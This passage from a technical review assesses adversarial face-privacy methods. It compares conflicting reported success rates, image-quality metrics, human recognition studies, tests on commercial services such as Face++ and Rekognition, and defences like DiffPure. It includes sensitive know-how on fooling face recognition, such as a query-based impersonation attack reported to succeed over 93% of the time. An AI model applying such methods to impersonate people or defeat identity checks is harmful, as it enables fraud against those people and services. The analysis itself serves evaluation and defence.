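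In the original paper, Sun and colleagues reported 76.01% for the default style alone and 77.9% to 79.1% for four others, which gives little reason to expect the number of styles to matter. In the new runs, the rates for five styles, three of them also in the original set, ranged from 33.75% to 52.75%. The choice of target mattered even more. With a single style, DiffAM's success against IRSE50 ranged from 2% to 64% across the four targets, so an average over four people is weak evidence of how the method would do with a fifth.

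The reproduction could still be missing something. DiffAM is sensitive to how it is trained. In an early run that the team discarded, using 50 training photographs instead of 200 cut its success rate against IRSE50 from 53% to 25%. Two other papers also report about 76% for DiffAM, and their results for individual recognisers differ from the original ones, which suggests that the figures were not simply copied.

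### One method, several scores

These are the impersonation rates that different papers give for the same methods on CelebA-HQ, all at a nominal FAR of 1%:

| Method | Source of the figures | IR152 (%) | IRSE50 (%) | FaceNet (%) | MobileFace (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN | Sun and colleagues | 35.1 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 50.7 | 44.9 |
| AMT-GAN | *Adv-CPG* | 12.1 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 48.0 | 29.5 |
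| TIP-IM | Sun and colleagues | 37.2 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 48.7 | 45.3 |
| TIP-IM | Wang and colleagues (Flux-Guard) | 50.0 | 72.1 | 11.5 | 79.0 | 53.1 |
| DiffProtect | Salar and colleagues | 60.1 | 67.8 | 35.2 | 64.3 | 56.9 |
| DiffProtect | *Adv-CPG* | 58.6 | 79.3 | 24.7 | 75.9 | 59.6 |
| DiffProtect | Wang and colleagues (Flux-Guard) | 52.5 | 73.9 | 36.8 | 71.1 | 58.6 |
| DiffAM | Sun and colleagues | 63.1 | 92.0 | 64.7 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
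| DiffAM | *Adv-CPG* | 65.1 | 89.7 | 63.0 | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| DiffAM | Wang and colleagues (Flux-Guard) | 69.5 | 93.6 | 53.7 | 87.0 | 75.9 |
| DiffAM | Parlayıcı and colleagues | 28.2 | 45.5 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 31.6 |

Two papers that use the same thresholds report rates for AMT-GAN that differ by up to 23.7 points on a single recogniser. TIP-IM's rate against FaceNet is 40.7% in one paper and 11.5% in another. The three averages for DiffProtect are within 3 points of each other, but the individual rates differ by as much as 12 points. A new method's 5-point lead over an old one could easily come from the choice of target faces, how the pictures were cropped, or which paper's figures were used for the old method.

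The AMT-GAN rates in the Flux-Guard paper are those of Sun and colleagues, cut to one decimal place. The 2026 comparison table by Ahmadieh and Karimian includes seven older methods that also appear in *Adv-CPG*, with eight success rates for each. Strangely, 53 of its 56 rates for these methods are exactly 0.97 times those in *Adv-CPG* after rounding, and the other three are close enough that the differences could be typing errors. For example, DiffAM's 89.66% against IRSE50 becomes 86.97%, and TIP-IM's 57.29% becomes 55.57%.

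This makes it unlikely that the figures are new measurements, as does the constant ratio between DiffAttack's results and ADV-TGD's. Adv-CPG's own results appear in the newer table without the reduction, except for one figure that is a point lower, so its average lead over DiffAM grows from 2.9 points in the original paper to 5.2 in the newer table.

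## Whether people still see a natural photo of the same person

Even with aligned faces and correct thresholds, a success rate doesn't show whether people would still recognise the person in the photo. Researchers working on these methods usually claim that people would. In the Flux-Guard paper, Wang and colleagues require a protected picture to look natural and people to still see the same identity in it. Le and Carlsson set the same goal for DiffPrivate's Perturb mode. The usual evidence for these claims is a set of image-quality scores that software computes without any human judgments.

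### What the image scores measure

The Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, compares two sets of pictures. A neural network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features. With $\mu$ for the average list in a set and $\Sigma$ for how the features vary together, the distance between real pictures $r$ and generated pictures $g$ is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

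A lower FID is better, and two identical sets of images score 0. In the DiffProtect paper, Liu and colleagues report an FID of 0 for unaltered photographs, so they evidently use the originals as the real set. FID never compares a picture with its own original, so it would still be 0 if someone shuffled those originals so that each person's "protected" picture was an untouched portrait of somebody else.

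The results also show that FID only loosely tracks the size of an edit. The FID was 33.4 with DiffProtect's limit on the semantic code at 0.02 and improved to 27.6 with a looser limit of 0.03, although human raters found that larger edits looked less like the person in the original photo. The second run used 100 denoising steps for the final image instead of 50, which probably improved the reconstruction more than the larger edit harmed it.

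Two other scores compare each picture with its original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between their pixel values:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in two pictures and averages the results. Higher scores mean the pictures are more alike, and identical pictures score 1. In the *DiffAttack* paper, Ahmadieh and Karimian treat an SSIM near 1 as a sign that skin texture and bone structure have survived and that people will still see the same identity. But SSIM gives every patch the same weight, whether it shows a wall or an eyelid. In a portrait with plenty of unchanged hair and background, a narrower nose affects few patches and barely lowers the average.

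The comparison table in that paper shows how much the three scores can disagree:

| Method | SSIM (higher is better) | PSNR in decibels (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 0.961 | 24.54 | 27.58 |
| TIP-IM | 0.924 | 33.21 | 38.73 |
| Adv-CPG | 0.897 | 29.99 | 26.07 |
| DiffAM | 0.886 | 20.53 | 26.10 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 0.805 | 28.85 | 22.58 |
| DiffAIM | 0.739 | 25.39 | 23.23 |

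A different method scores best on each metric. DiffAttack has the best SSIM but the second-worst FID and PSNR. TIP-IM has the best PSNR and the second-best SSIM but the worst FID, and Ahmadieh and Karimian describe its images as severely degraded, with ghosting and unnatural skin.

DiffAttack can have a high SSIM and a low PSNR if its changes are smooth. Its PSNR corresponds to a typical error of about 15 steps on the 255-step scale. Making every pixel 15 steps brighter would give almost the same PSNR and, in the mid-tones, an SSIM of about 0.99. Nobody would take the brighter picture for a different person, but a small change to the spacing of the eyes could score just as well and produce a different face. Ahmadieh and Karimian say that people cannot tell DiffAttack's pictures from genuine photographs, but they report no test with viewers.

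Le and Carlsson prefer a fourth score, LPIPS, which measures how much two pictures differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. They argue that it follows human judgment more closely than SSIM does, particularly for texture and colour. On CelebA-HQ, DiffPrivate's Perturb mode scored 0.05, where lower is better, compared with 0.14 for the GAN-based StyleAdv. But two noise methods did about as well, Fawkes with 0.04 and PGD with 0.06, even though Le and Carlsson say the noise from both is visible. Fawkes scores well partly because it minimises LPIPS while making its pictures.

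These scores can still help catch a blurry or badly reconstructed picture. None of them measures whether two pictures show the same person, so evidence that identity is preserved has to come from people.

### Ratings of DiffProtect's faces

Liu and colleagues ran such a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They picked 50 photographs at random from their CelebA-HQ test set and edited each with six limits on the semantic code. Ten workers saw each original next to its altered version and rated how likely it was that both showed the same person, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (extremely likely).

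| Limit on the edit | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 8.9 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

They chose 0.03 for their main experiments and recommend staying at or below it because they say identity survives. The average rating of 7.0 is weak support for that, since the paper does not report the spread. Most faces may have looked fairly similar to the original person, or two thirds may have been rated 10 and the rest 1, which gives the same average. At 0.05, the average was 5.5, the middle of the scale.

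The task was also easier than recognising someone in ordinary life, because the two pictures shared the same pose, lighting, clothes and background, which all suggest the same person. A rating of 7 is hard to interpret without ratings for pairs of unaltered photographs, or for pairs of different people who look alike.

The ratings also can't be compared directly with the machine results. DiffProtect's 78.4% success rate at this setting is the share of faces that matched a target, while the raters judged whether each face still looked like the sitter. Liu and colleagues did not report how often the recogniser still matched the sitter. They varied only the size of the edit in this study, so it is unknown how much their optional penalty on changes to facial shape would have raised the ratings.

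### People and a recogniser on the same kinds of edit

In a closer comparison, Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 30 pairs, 20 of the same person and 10 of different people. In the same-person pairs, one photograph was unaltered and the other was unaltered, edited with DiffPrivate, or edited with BoundStyle, the team's GAN-based attack. The photographs came at random from a combined pool of LFW and VGG-Face.

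Both attacks limit how far the edit can move the latent code. This limit sets the attack's strength, but the two attacks' scales are not comparable. The table shows the participants' answers alongside the results for an undefended ResNet recogniser at a FAR of 1%. The last column is the average of the two ResNet rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each collection (216 and 156).

| Edit | Strength | People, both collections (%) | ResNet, LFW (%) | ResNet, VGG-Face (%) | ResNet, combined (%) |
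|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | about 85 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99 |
| DiffPrivate | 2 | 69.8 | 98.6 | 67.7 | 86 |
| DiffPrivate | 3 | 67.2 | 93.5 | 51.0 | 76 |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 30.3 | 54 |
| DiffPrivate | 5 | 54.5 | 41.7 | 22.6 | 34 |
| DiffPrivate | 6 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 27 |
| BoundStyle | 1 | 64.8 | 93.5 | 84.0 | 90 |
| BoundStyle | 1.5 | 57.3 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 79 |
| BoundStyle | 2 | 48.2 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 66 |
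| BoundStyle | 3 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 37 |

Every edited pair shows the same person, so a figure below 50% means most answers were "different". That happened with DiffPrivate at strength 6 and with BoundStyle at strengths 2 and 3.

DiffPrivate's edits fooled the ResNet recogniser much more often than they fooled people only at strengths 5 and 6, where people recognised about half the faces. At strength 3, the recogniser matched 76% of the faces and people matched 67%. With BoundStyle, the recogniser did better than people at the three lower strengths, by 18 to 25 percentage points. At the highest strength, the gap is within the margin of error for the human result.

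People were also less accurate than the recogniser on unaltered pairs, so it is fairer to compare each with its own accuracy on those pairs. At strength 3 of DiffPrivate, people kept 79% of that accuracy and the recogniser kept 76%, so the edit affected both about equally. At strength 5, people kept 64% and the recogniser 34%. DiffPrivate can therefore affect a machine more than it affects people, but only with edits that also reduce people's accuracy by about a third. BoundStyle at its weakest setting affected people more than the recogniser, with people keeping 76% of their accuracy and the recogniser 90%.

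The difference between the two attacks fits the earlier finding that DiffPrivate relies partly on imperceptible noise, which would mislead the recogniser without changing how the face looks to people. BoundStyle makes visible changes, such as thinning hair or a new beard, and people use many of the same features to recognise a face.

Several things limit this comparison:

- The participants were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and the margins of error are about six points either way.
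- Shapira and colleagues pooled the two collections for people but not for machines. At strength 3, the recogniser's results on LFW and VGG-Face differ by more than 40 points. People might also have done much better on one collection, for example 80% on LFW and 50% on VGG-Face, which would average to about the observed 67%.
- They do not say which recogniser the edited pictures in the viewer study were made against, so people may not have judged the same pictures that ResNet did.
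- The DiffPrivate edits came from a version with a strict limit on the latent change. The original has no such limit and stops once it has fooled a recogniser, so it's unclear which strength is closest to what a user would get.

The recogniser probably also looks worse than it should because the ResNet results are for white-box attacks, which are the attacker's best case, and DiffPrivate's images transferred poorly between types of network.

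The recogniser and the participants also used different thresholds. The recogniser accepted only 1% of strangers, while the participants set their own standard and probably accepted many more, since they got about 15% of unaltered pairs wrong. If the recogniser accepted as many strangers as people did, it would match more of the edited faces.

At the strengths where DiffPrivate clearly defeats the recogniser, roughly half the viewers no longer see the same person. This is a serious problem for the claim that natural edits hide a face from machines while leaving it recognisable to people. Friends, the people a user most wants to be recognised by, would probably recognise an edited face more often than someone comparing two photographs of a stranger.

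### Noise keeps the identity better

Pixel noise has the opposite weakness. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways of hiding identity on 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people. They counted how often three recognisers (ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace) failed to match an altered face to its original. At a FAR of 1%, the noise attack TIP-IM succeeded on 85.6% of faces, DiffAM on 0.1%, and Salar and colleagues' method on none.

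Wei and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the faces still showed the same person. People and machines ranked methods similarly within a family, such as noise attacks, but not across families. The researchers explain that noise designed to fool recognisers leaves the face plainly recognisable to people. The claim that attacks fool machines but not people therefore fits noise attacks better than it fits the natural-looking edits that were supposed to replace them.

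The failure of the two diffusion methods is harder to interpret. Both are designed mainly to make a face match a target, but this test measures only whether it stops matching the sitter. Wei and colleagues add that DiffAM is trained against four older recognisers and transfers imperfectly to modern ones. Comparing a face with the photograph it was made from also makes dodging harder.

Diffusion also had no clear lead in image quality. The study's quality score runs from 0 to 1 and combines LPIPS with NIQE, which estimates how natural a picture looks without using the original. DiffAM scored 0.471, TIP-IM 0.446 and Salar and colleagues' method 0.371, barely above the 0.362 for PGD, a basic noise attack. Because LPIPS measures change from the original, it penalises make-up even when the make-up looks good.

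### Make-up and demographic differences

That is a general problem with scoring make-up. DiffAM has the lowest PSNR of the six methods in the comparison table, unsurprisingly, because it deliberately changes the colour of lips, eyes and skin. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (2022), which introduced AMT-GAN, concludes that the popular quality scores are unsuitable for make-up transfer and that the field needs a new way to decide which of two faces looks more natural.

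The AMT-GAN researchers also report that their attack is stronger, and its pictures look better, on female faces. They attribute this to the unequal numbers of men and women in the data used to train make-up transfer, and expect a broader dataset to solve the problem. That might improve how make-up looks on men's faces, but a man's friends would still notice lipstick if he never wears it.

Make-up transfer can also affect the shape of a face. AMT-GAN sometimes shifts facial structure slightly out of place, despite losses designed to prevent it. Wei and colleagues ran a landmark detector on DiffAM's pictures and found that the landmarks had moved by an average of roughly 4% of the distance between the eyes, compared with about 1.6% for PGD's noise. Some of DiffAM's shift may be detector error caused by the make-up, so it doesn't prove that the face itself changed.

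There is little evidence that diffusion methods work equally well for everyone. Liu and colleagues say that DiffProtect works across genders, ages and races, and sometimes makes people look more attractive, but they give no results by group. Le and Carlsson acknowledge that Stable Diffusion is occasionally biased towards certain demographic groups, which could make DiffPrivate's results uneven. DiffPrivate's Edit mode can also change a face along attributes labelled "Young", "Male", "Pale Skin" and "Big Nose". Those edits may look natural, but some change features people would use to describe the person.

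The choice of target may also matter, because an edit could well be more visible when the sitter and the target look less alike. Ahmadieh and Karimian say that existing attacks often fail when the two differ in gender or demographic group. They present DiffAttack as a solution but do not report success rates or image quality separately for such pairs.

Wei and colleagues have the broadest data on how results vary by sex and ethnicity, with near-equal numbers of men and women and seven ethnic categories. Their overall score combines privacy, image quality and how well attributes such as age and expression survive. For any one method, the score differed by at most 0.035 between men and women and by at most 0.064 between ethnic groups. DiffAM's range across ethnic groups was 0.039, the fourth widest of the twelve methods. Wei and colleagues conclude that the methods are largely neutral between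 groups.

That conclusion is too broad to show whether the pictures look equally good for all groups. The overall score depends heavily on a method's weakest component, and DiffAM's weakness is that it fails to fool the recognisers. If it fails about equally for every group, the overall scores will be similar even if the pictures look worse for some.

More worryingly, Wei and colleagues found in the same paper that the edits changed a classifier's estimates of ethnicity. On a scale where 1 means no change, DiffAM scored 0.698 and Salar and colleagues' method 0.680, so on average about 30% of the classifier's probability moved to other categories. The edits may have changed how people would perceive the sitter's ethnicity, or the classifier may be easy to disturb, since TIP-IM scored 0.701 with noise alone. Ratings from viewers, broken down by group, would show which explanation is right.

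### Whether viewers notice the editing

A face can look like its owner and still look edited. The DiffProtect study and the one by Shapira and colleagues asked only whether two pictures showed the same person, not whether they looked edited. Researchers mostly judge that themselves, by eye. Le and Carlsson report visible noise in pictures from three pixel-based methods and distortions in those from two GAN-based ones, and judge their own pictures the most pleasing. Ahmadieh and Karimian criticise DiffAM for heavy purple tones and Adv-Diffusion for changes that spread into the hair and background. These observations may well be accurate, but the people making them are promoting a competing method and know which method made each picture.

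A better test would show viewers one picture at a time, without the original, and ask whether someone had edited it. Some pictures should be untouched, so that researchers can count false alarms. Others should be photographs that the diffusion model has reconstructed without any attack, because the quality of the result depends on how well the model rebuilds the photograph, as Le and Carlsson note. If viewers flagged the adversarial pictures more often than these reconstructions, the attack itself would be leaving visible traces. Equal rates would mean that the problem was the generator.

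## Tests on commercial face-recognition services

Face++, Tencent Cloud, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business) and Amazon Rekognition sell online face comparison. A customer uploads two photographs and gets a score, usually from 0 to 100, for how likely they are to show the same person. The services are black boxes, which makes them a more realistic test of transfer than the four recognisers that most papers use. However, papers on diffusion methods usually report only the scores, not how many of the altered faces the service would have accepted.

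### Scores for diffusion methods

| Method | Service | Photographs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffProtect (2023) | Face++ | CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, number not stated | Average scores of 62.8 and 58.0 |
| Salar and colleagues (2025) | Face++, Tencent | 100 from CelebA-HQ, 100 from LADN | Highest scores of five methods, shown in a chart |
| DiffAIM (2025) | Face++, Aliyun | 100 from CelebA-HQ, 100 from LADN | Average scores of about 72 and 55 |
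| DiffAttack (2026) | Face++ | A few example pictures | Scores such as 76.6 and 76.1 |

These scores all compare the altered face with the target person, so they measure impersonation. None of the four papers applies a match threshold or reports a success rate for a commercial service. Three of the four methods are meant to protect privacy, but the papers don't report how strongly the services still match the altered face to the person originally photographed. An altered photograph that scores 72 against the target could still score 90 against that person.

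The evidence for DiffAttack is the weakest, because Ahmadieh and Karimian give scores only for pictures chosen as illustrations. Even among these, a picture made with the older Adv-Diffusion scored 78.4, higher than both DiffAttack scores in the table. One made with the noise attack TIP-IM scored 75.7. Ahmadieh and Karimian conclude that Face++ identifies their pictures as the target, but they don't say what score counts as a match.

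The choice of target photograph also affects how hard the test is. Salar and colleagues tested their images against photographs of the target people that they had not used to make the images. Liu and colleagues say only that they compared DiffProtect's faces with "the target identity image". If this was the photograph used to optimise the faces, the test was easier than matching a new photograph of the same person.

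The average Face++ score was about 60 for DiffProtect in 2023 and 72 for DiffAIM in 2025, but the difference doesn't show how much the methods improved. The two papers used different photographs, and a provider can replace its model at any time without telling researchers. None of the four papers reports the model version behind its scores. Comparing methods within a single paper is safer, as Salar and colleagues did when they tested DiffProtect, DiffAM and two GAN-based methods alongside their own.

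Scores from different services aren't comparable because each provider uses its own scale. DiffAIM scored 72 on Face++ and 55 on Aliyun, but the 55 could represent an equally strong match or even a stronger one.

### Why an average score is not a success rate

DiffProtect's altered faces scored an average of 62.8 on CelebA-HQ, but an average doesn't show how many faces would pass a given threshold. If the threshold were 70 and every face scored 62.8, none would pass. If 63 out of 100 scored 95 and the other 37 scored 8, the average would be the same, but 63 would pass.

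An average does put some limits on the success rate. For scores between 0 and 100 with an average of $m$, and a threshold of $T$,

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{m-T}{100-T}\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{ASR} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{m}{T}\right)$$

With an average score of 62.8, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 78.5% at a threshold of 80, or from 7% to 100% at a threshold of 60. The lower limits assume that the successful faces all score 100 and the rest fall just short of the threshold. The upper limits assume that the successful faces only just reach the threshold and the rest score 0.

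The threshold matters just as much with real scores. When Parlayıcı and colleagues tested noise attacks on Amazon Rekognition, one set of altered photographs scored an average of 63.0, very close to DiffProtect's average on Face++. To test dodging, they compared each altered photograph with its original. At a threshold of 10, 91% of the photographs still matched, compared with 46% at 80 and 35% at 90.

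Amazon documents 80 as the threshold for a match on Rekognition. Face++ documents a threshold for a FAR of 0.1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the Face++ threshold with 300 pairs of unaltered photographs of different people. Five pairs (1.7%) passed, while the documented rate predicts an average of 0.3 pairs. The margin of error runs from 0.5% to 3.8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Face++ may have set its threshold using a different kind of photograph. Researchers need to measure the FAR on their own photographs even when a provider documents one.

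### Success rates on Face++

For their Face++ test, Parlayıcı and colleagues set the threshold at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1%, measured on the 300 pairs of strangers, then counted how many of 99 altered photographs no longer matched their originals.

The team ran two noise attacks, MI-FGSM and SSM-Attack, each in its usual form and again with alignment included in the optimisation. The table gives their dodging success rates in the laboratory, where IR152 was the hidden recogniser, and on the service.

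| Attack | IR152, whole photograph (%) | IR152, aligned face (%) | Face++ (%) | Margin of error for Face++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 7.1 to 20.2 |
| MI-FGSM, optimised through alignment | 76.0 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 46.5 to 66.7 |
| SSM-Attack | 100.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 | 51.5 to 71.7 |
| SSM-Attack, optimised through alignment | 99.0 | 99.0 | 88.9 | 81.8 to 94.9 |

The usual laboratory test, which uses whole photographs, predicted that MI-FGSM would protect 72.0% of them, but it protected only 13.1% on Face++. The test on aligned faces predicted 13.0%. It was presumably more accurate because Face++ also aligns faces before comparing them. Across all four rows, predictions from whole photographs were off by an average of 31.7 percentage points, and those from aligned faces by 7.2.

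The almost perfect prediction for MI-FGSM is partly luck. With only 99 photographs, the true rate on Face++ could easily be 8% or 19%. The other three predictions from aligned faces were 8 to 10 points too high.

The prediction also depends on which laboratory recogniser is used in place of the service. Both attacks did much worse on the three newer recognisers than on the four standard ones. A laboratory test with aligned faces can therefore show that an attack is much weaker than tests on whole photographs suggest, but it can't reliably predict the success rate on a particular service.

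Face++ uses a different network from the laboratory test and also prepares photographs differently, so the gap may not be due entirely to alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues rely more on a comparison within the service, where both versions of an attack are tested against the same hidden network. Including alignment in the optimisation raised success on Face++ by 43.4 points for MI-FGSM and 27.3 points for SSM-Attack, which is good evidence that preparing for alignment helps against a real service.

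These attacks all use noise. The team did not test any diffusion-made faces on Face++, and the drop for a diffusion method might be much smaller than the one from 72% to 13%. In the team's laboratory tests, DiffAM's make-up edits still worked well after alignment. To find out how well they work on Face++, researchers would need to measure the threshold, as this trial did, and compare the edited faces with both the target and the owner.

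### Results on Amazon Rekognition

The team also tested the attacks on Rekognition with 100 photographs. The table shows the share of altered photographs that no longer matched their originals at different thresholds.

| Rekognition threshold | MI-FGSM (%) | MI-FGSM, through alignment (%) | SSM-Attack (%) | SSM-Attack, through alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| 50 | 5 | 38 | 10 | 53 |
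| 80 (documented for a match) | 8 | 54 | 18 | 74 |
| 90 | 13 | 65 | 32 | 78 |

At the documented threshold of 80, the ordinary attacks did even worse than on Face++. SSM-Attack protected 18% of photographs, after protecting all of them in the usual laboratory test. The more realistic laboratory test, which used aligned faces, had predicted 72%, which was 54 points too high. Across the four attacks, that test was off by an average of 23.8 points, compared with 48.2 for the test on whole photographs.

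These rates are hard to compare with the others because the team could not find a single Rekognition threshold corresponding to a FAR of 1%. The 300 pairs of strangers scored 0.94 on average and never above 10, so every threshold from 10 to 90 gave a measured FAR of zero. The usual method, which takes the score that 1% of stranger pairs reach, gives a threshold of 5.4. At that threshold, MI-FGSM protected nobody and SSM-Attack protected 6%. The team therefore reports results for the whole range of thresholds.

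A service with no false matches in 300 pairs has a measured FAR of zero, but its true FAR could still be as high as about 1.2%. A sample this small can't distinguish a FAR of one in a thousand from one in a million, a difference that would matter a great deal in a large search.

Strangers' scores were so far below Rekognition's documented threshold of 80 that a customer could lower it to 50 without accepting any of the strangers in this sample. That would cut protection from 74% to 53% for the strongest attack and from 54% to 38% for MI-FGSM optimised through alignment. People who post altered photographs can't control this setting and usually won't know what it is.

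The same gap is an obstacle to impersonation. An attacker would have to raise a stranger's score from below 10 to 80, while dodging only requires lowering a score from near 100 to below 80. The dodging rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often impersonation would succeed on Rekognition.

### Attacks that learn from a service's answers

All the attacks tested so far in this section rely on transfer, so the attacker needs no access to the target system while making the picture. A query-based attack uses the scores the target returns, so it depends less on how closely any surrogate models resemble the target. But the attacker needs an account or some other way to send pictures and see the results.

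*SAP-DIFF* (2025) describes an impersonation attack that uses a diffusion model to design a patch for part of the face, then improves the patch over repeated queries. The paper reports a higher success rate than earlier patch attacks with about 40% fewer queries. The reduction matters because repeated queries to a service cost money and may be noticed, especially if the pictures are nearly identical. However, a viewer may well notice a patch, so the attack is less relevant to natural-looking photographs than an edit spread across the face.

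The attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) needs much less interaction. The attacker chooses 100 face images in advance and sends them as a single batch, so no query depends on the answer to an earlier one. It doesn't need a surrogate that resembles the target system. On Amazon's face-comparison service, more than 93% of the resulting faces matched the target person at the default threshold, even though they looked like somebody else.

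That is far higher than any success rate in the Rekognition table at the documented threshold, but the two tests measure different things. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* creates new faces for impersonation, while Parlayıcı and colleagues altered existing photographs so that they would stop matching the people in them. A generated face is no use to someone who wants to post a recognisable picture of themselves. The result does show that a service isn't secure just because attacks transfer to it poorly, since an attacker who can see its scores may not need transfer.

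Querying a commercial service is also less attractive for privacy than for fraud, because people testing photographs to protect their privacy have to upload their own face to a face-recognition company, possibly many times. DiffPrivate's Edit mode needs only a few queries, but it still requires access to a system that returns results.

An attacker may also get more information from a comparison service than from the systems built on it. A developer with an account sees a numerical score, while someone using a bank's app may learn only whether the check passed. An attack that needs scores would have to be changed to work on the app, unless the attacker knew which service the bank used and could query it directly.

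The success rates in these trials also apply only to comparisons between two photographs. An altered photograph that no longer matches its original can still match another picture of the same person in a gallery. An altered face that passes the photo comparison in a remote identity check can still fail the liveness or document checks.

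## Defences tested against these images

A company that compares faces can try to remove an adversarial change before the photograph reaches its recogniser, retrain the recogniser so that the change stops working, or look for signs of editing. Most tests of the first two defences report robust accuracy, the share of altered photographs that the recogniser still matches correctly. For dodging, robust accuracy is 100% minus the attack success rate.

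The results depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the defence. An attacker who doesn't know about it optimises the image to fool the recogniser alone, and the defence is applied afterwards. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the optimisation, as some of the noise attacks did with alignment.

### Compression, blur and other filters

Filters are the defence that needs the least computation. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and feature squeezing rounds colours to a few levels. Total variation minimisation replaces the image with a similar one that has fewer small fluctuations. These filters weaken pixel noise but leave changes to the face, such as a longer chin or a new smile, mostly intact.

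Liu and colleagues tested DiffProtect under very harsh filters. One set the JPEG quality to 5 out of 100, and another cut each colour channel from 256 levels to 8. DiffProtect still impersonated its targets more often than the noise attacks and AMT-GAN did, but the results appear only in a chart.

Salar and colleagues used milder filters. Their strongest, which replaces each pixel with the average of a five-by-five square, lowered their method's impersonation rate by 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the recogniser. They call this a test against "adaptive adversaries", companies that adapt to the protection, but a fixed blur is about the least such a company could try.

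Le and Carlsson give the most detailed figures. They had full access to the recogniser but did not take the filters into account when making the images. The table shows the share of CelebA-HQ faces that stayed protected after each kind of cleaning. The last column is for DiffPure, a diffusion-based defence described below.

| Method | Type of change | Gaussian blur (%) | JPEG (%) | Total variation (%) | DiffPure (%) |
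|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Noise | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Fawkes | Noise | 49 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| AMT-GAN | GAN make-up | 29 | 23 | 32 | 10 |
| StyleAdv | GAN edit | 80 | 78 | 82 | 60 |
| DiffPrivate | Diffusion | 96 | 97 | 92 | 35 |

Filters hardly affected DiffPrivate here. It did a little worse on FFHQ, where 78% of faces stayed protected after total variation minimisation and 84% to 93% after the other filters.

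Shapira and colleagues got a very different result with their version of DiffPrivate. When the attacker did not know about the filters, filtering raised a ResNet recogniser's robust accuracy by up to 31.5 points. The same filters added at most 6.0 points against BoundStyle, the team's GAN-based attack.

DiffPrivate's stopping rule may explain much of the gap. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, many faces probably ended up just below the threshold because the attack stopped early. Suppose the threshold is 0.27 and a filter raises each altered face's similarity to the real person by 0.05. A face at 0.26 rises to 0.31 and matches again, while one at 0.10 rises to 0.15 and stays protected. Le and Carlsson's original version stops early only once it has also fooled a second recogniser, and it has no limit on the edit. Le and Carlsson also used a FAR of 0.1% rather than 1%, which makes dodging easier.

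Filters also remove detail from ordinary photographs, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Le and Carlsson report how many unaltered faces their filters caused the recogniser to miss. That number could be large at a JPEG quality of 5.

### How DiffPure cleans a photograph

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), it has become the standard diffusion-based defence for images. DiffPure adds noise to the suspect photograph and then has a diffusion model remove it. If the photograph is the original $x$ plus an adversarial change $\delta$, the noisy version at step $t$ is

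$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

With enough noise $\varepsilon$, a fine pattern in $\delta$ becomes indistinguishable from the noise, and the model removes both. Broad changes survive much better because random noise averages out over an area. If the noise typically shifts each pixel by 20 steps on the 255-step scale, it shifts the average brightness of a 100-pixel patch by only about 2 steps, so the model can still detect an edit that darkens the whole patch by 10 steps.

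The defender has to add enough noise to remove the adversarial change without removing the details that distinguish one person from another. Nie and colleagues found that adding less noise improved accuracy on clean images but lowered robust accuracy somewhat. Their tests on faces don't settle how this trade-off affects recognition, because the task was to classify attributes such as whether someone wears glasses. A purifier could preserve the glasses and still change the face enough to prevent a match.

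### Whether diffusion-made faces resist DiffPure

Liu and colleagues report that DiffProtect resists DiffPure much better than older attacks do, and Le and Carlsson make a similar claim for DiffPrivate. But Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPure raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points. DiffPure lowered robust accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 6.0 points.

| | DiffProtect's test | DiffPrivate's test | Shapira and colleagues' test of DiffPrivate |
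|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Matches a target | Fails to match its original | Fails to match another photograph of the sitter |
| Access to the recogniser | None | Full | Full, but without the defence |
| FAR | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Limit on the edit | Yes | No | Yes |
| DiffPure strength | 0.0075 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result | Better than older attacks, shown in a chart | 35% still protected | Robust accuracy up by as much as 36.6 points |

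The disagreement over DiffPrivate is mostly about how to describe the result. Le and Carlsson report protection of 92% to 98% after filters but only 35% after DiffPure. They base their claim on a comparison with the noise attacks, whose protection fell to zero after DiffPure. But DiffPure would still expose about two thirds of a DiffPrivate user's photographs.

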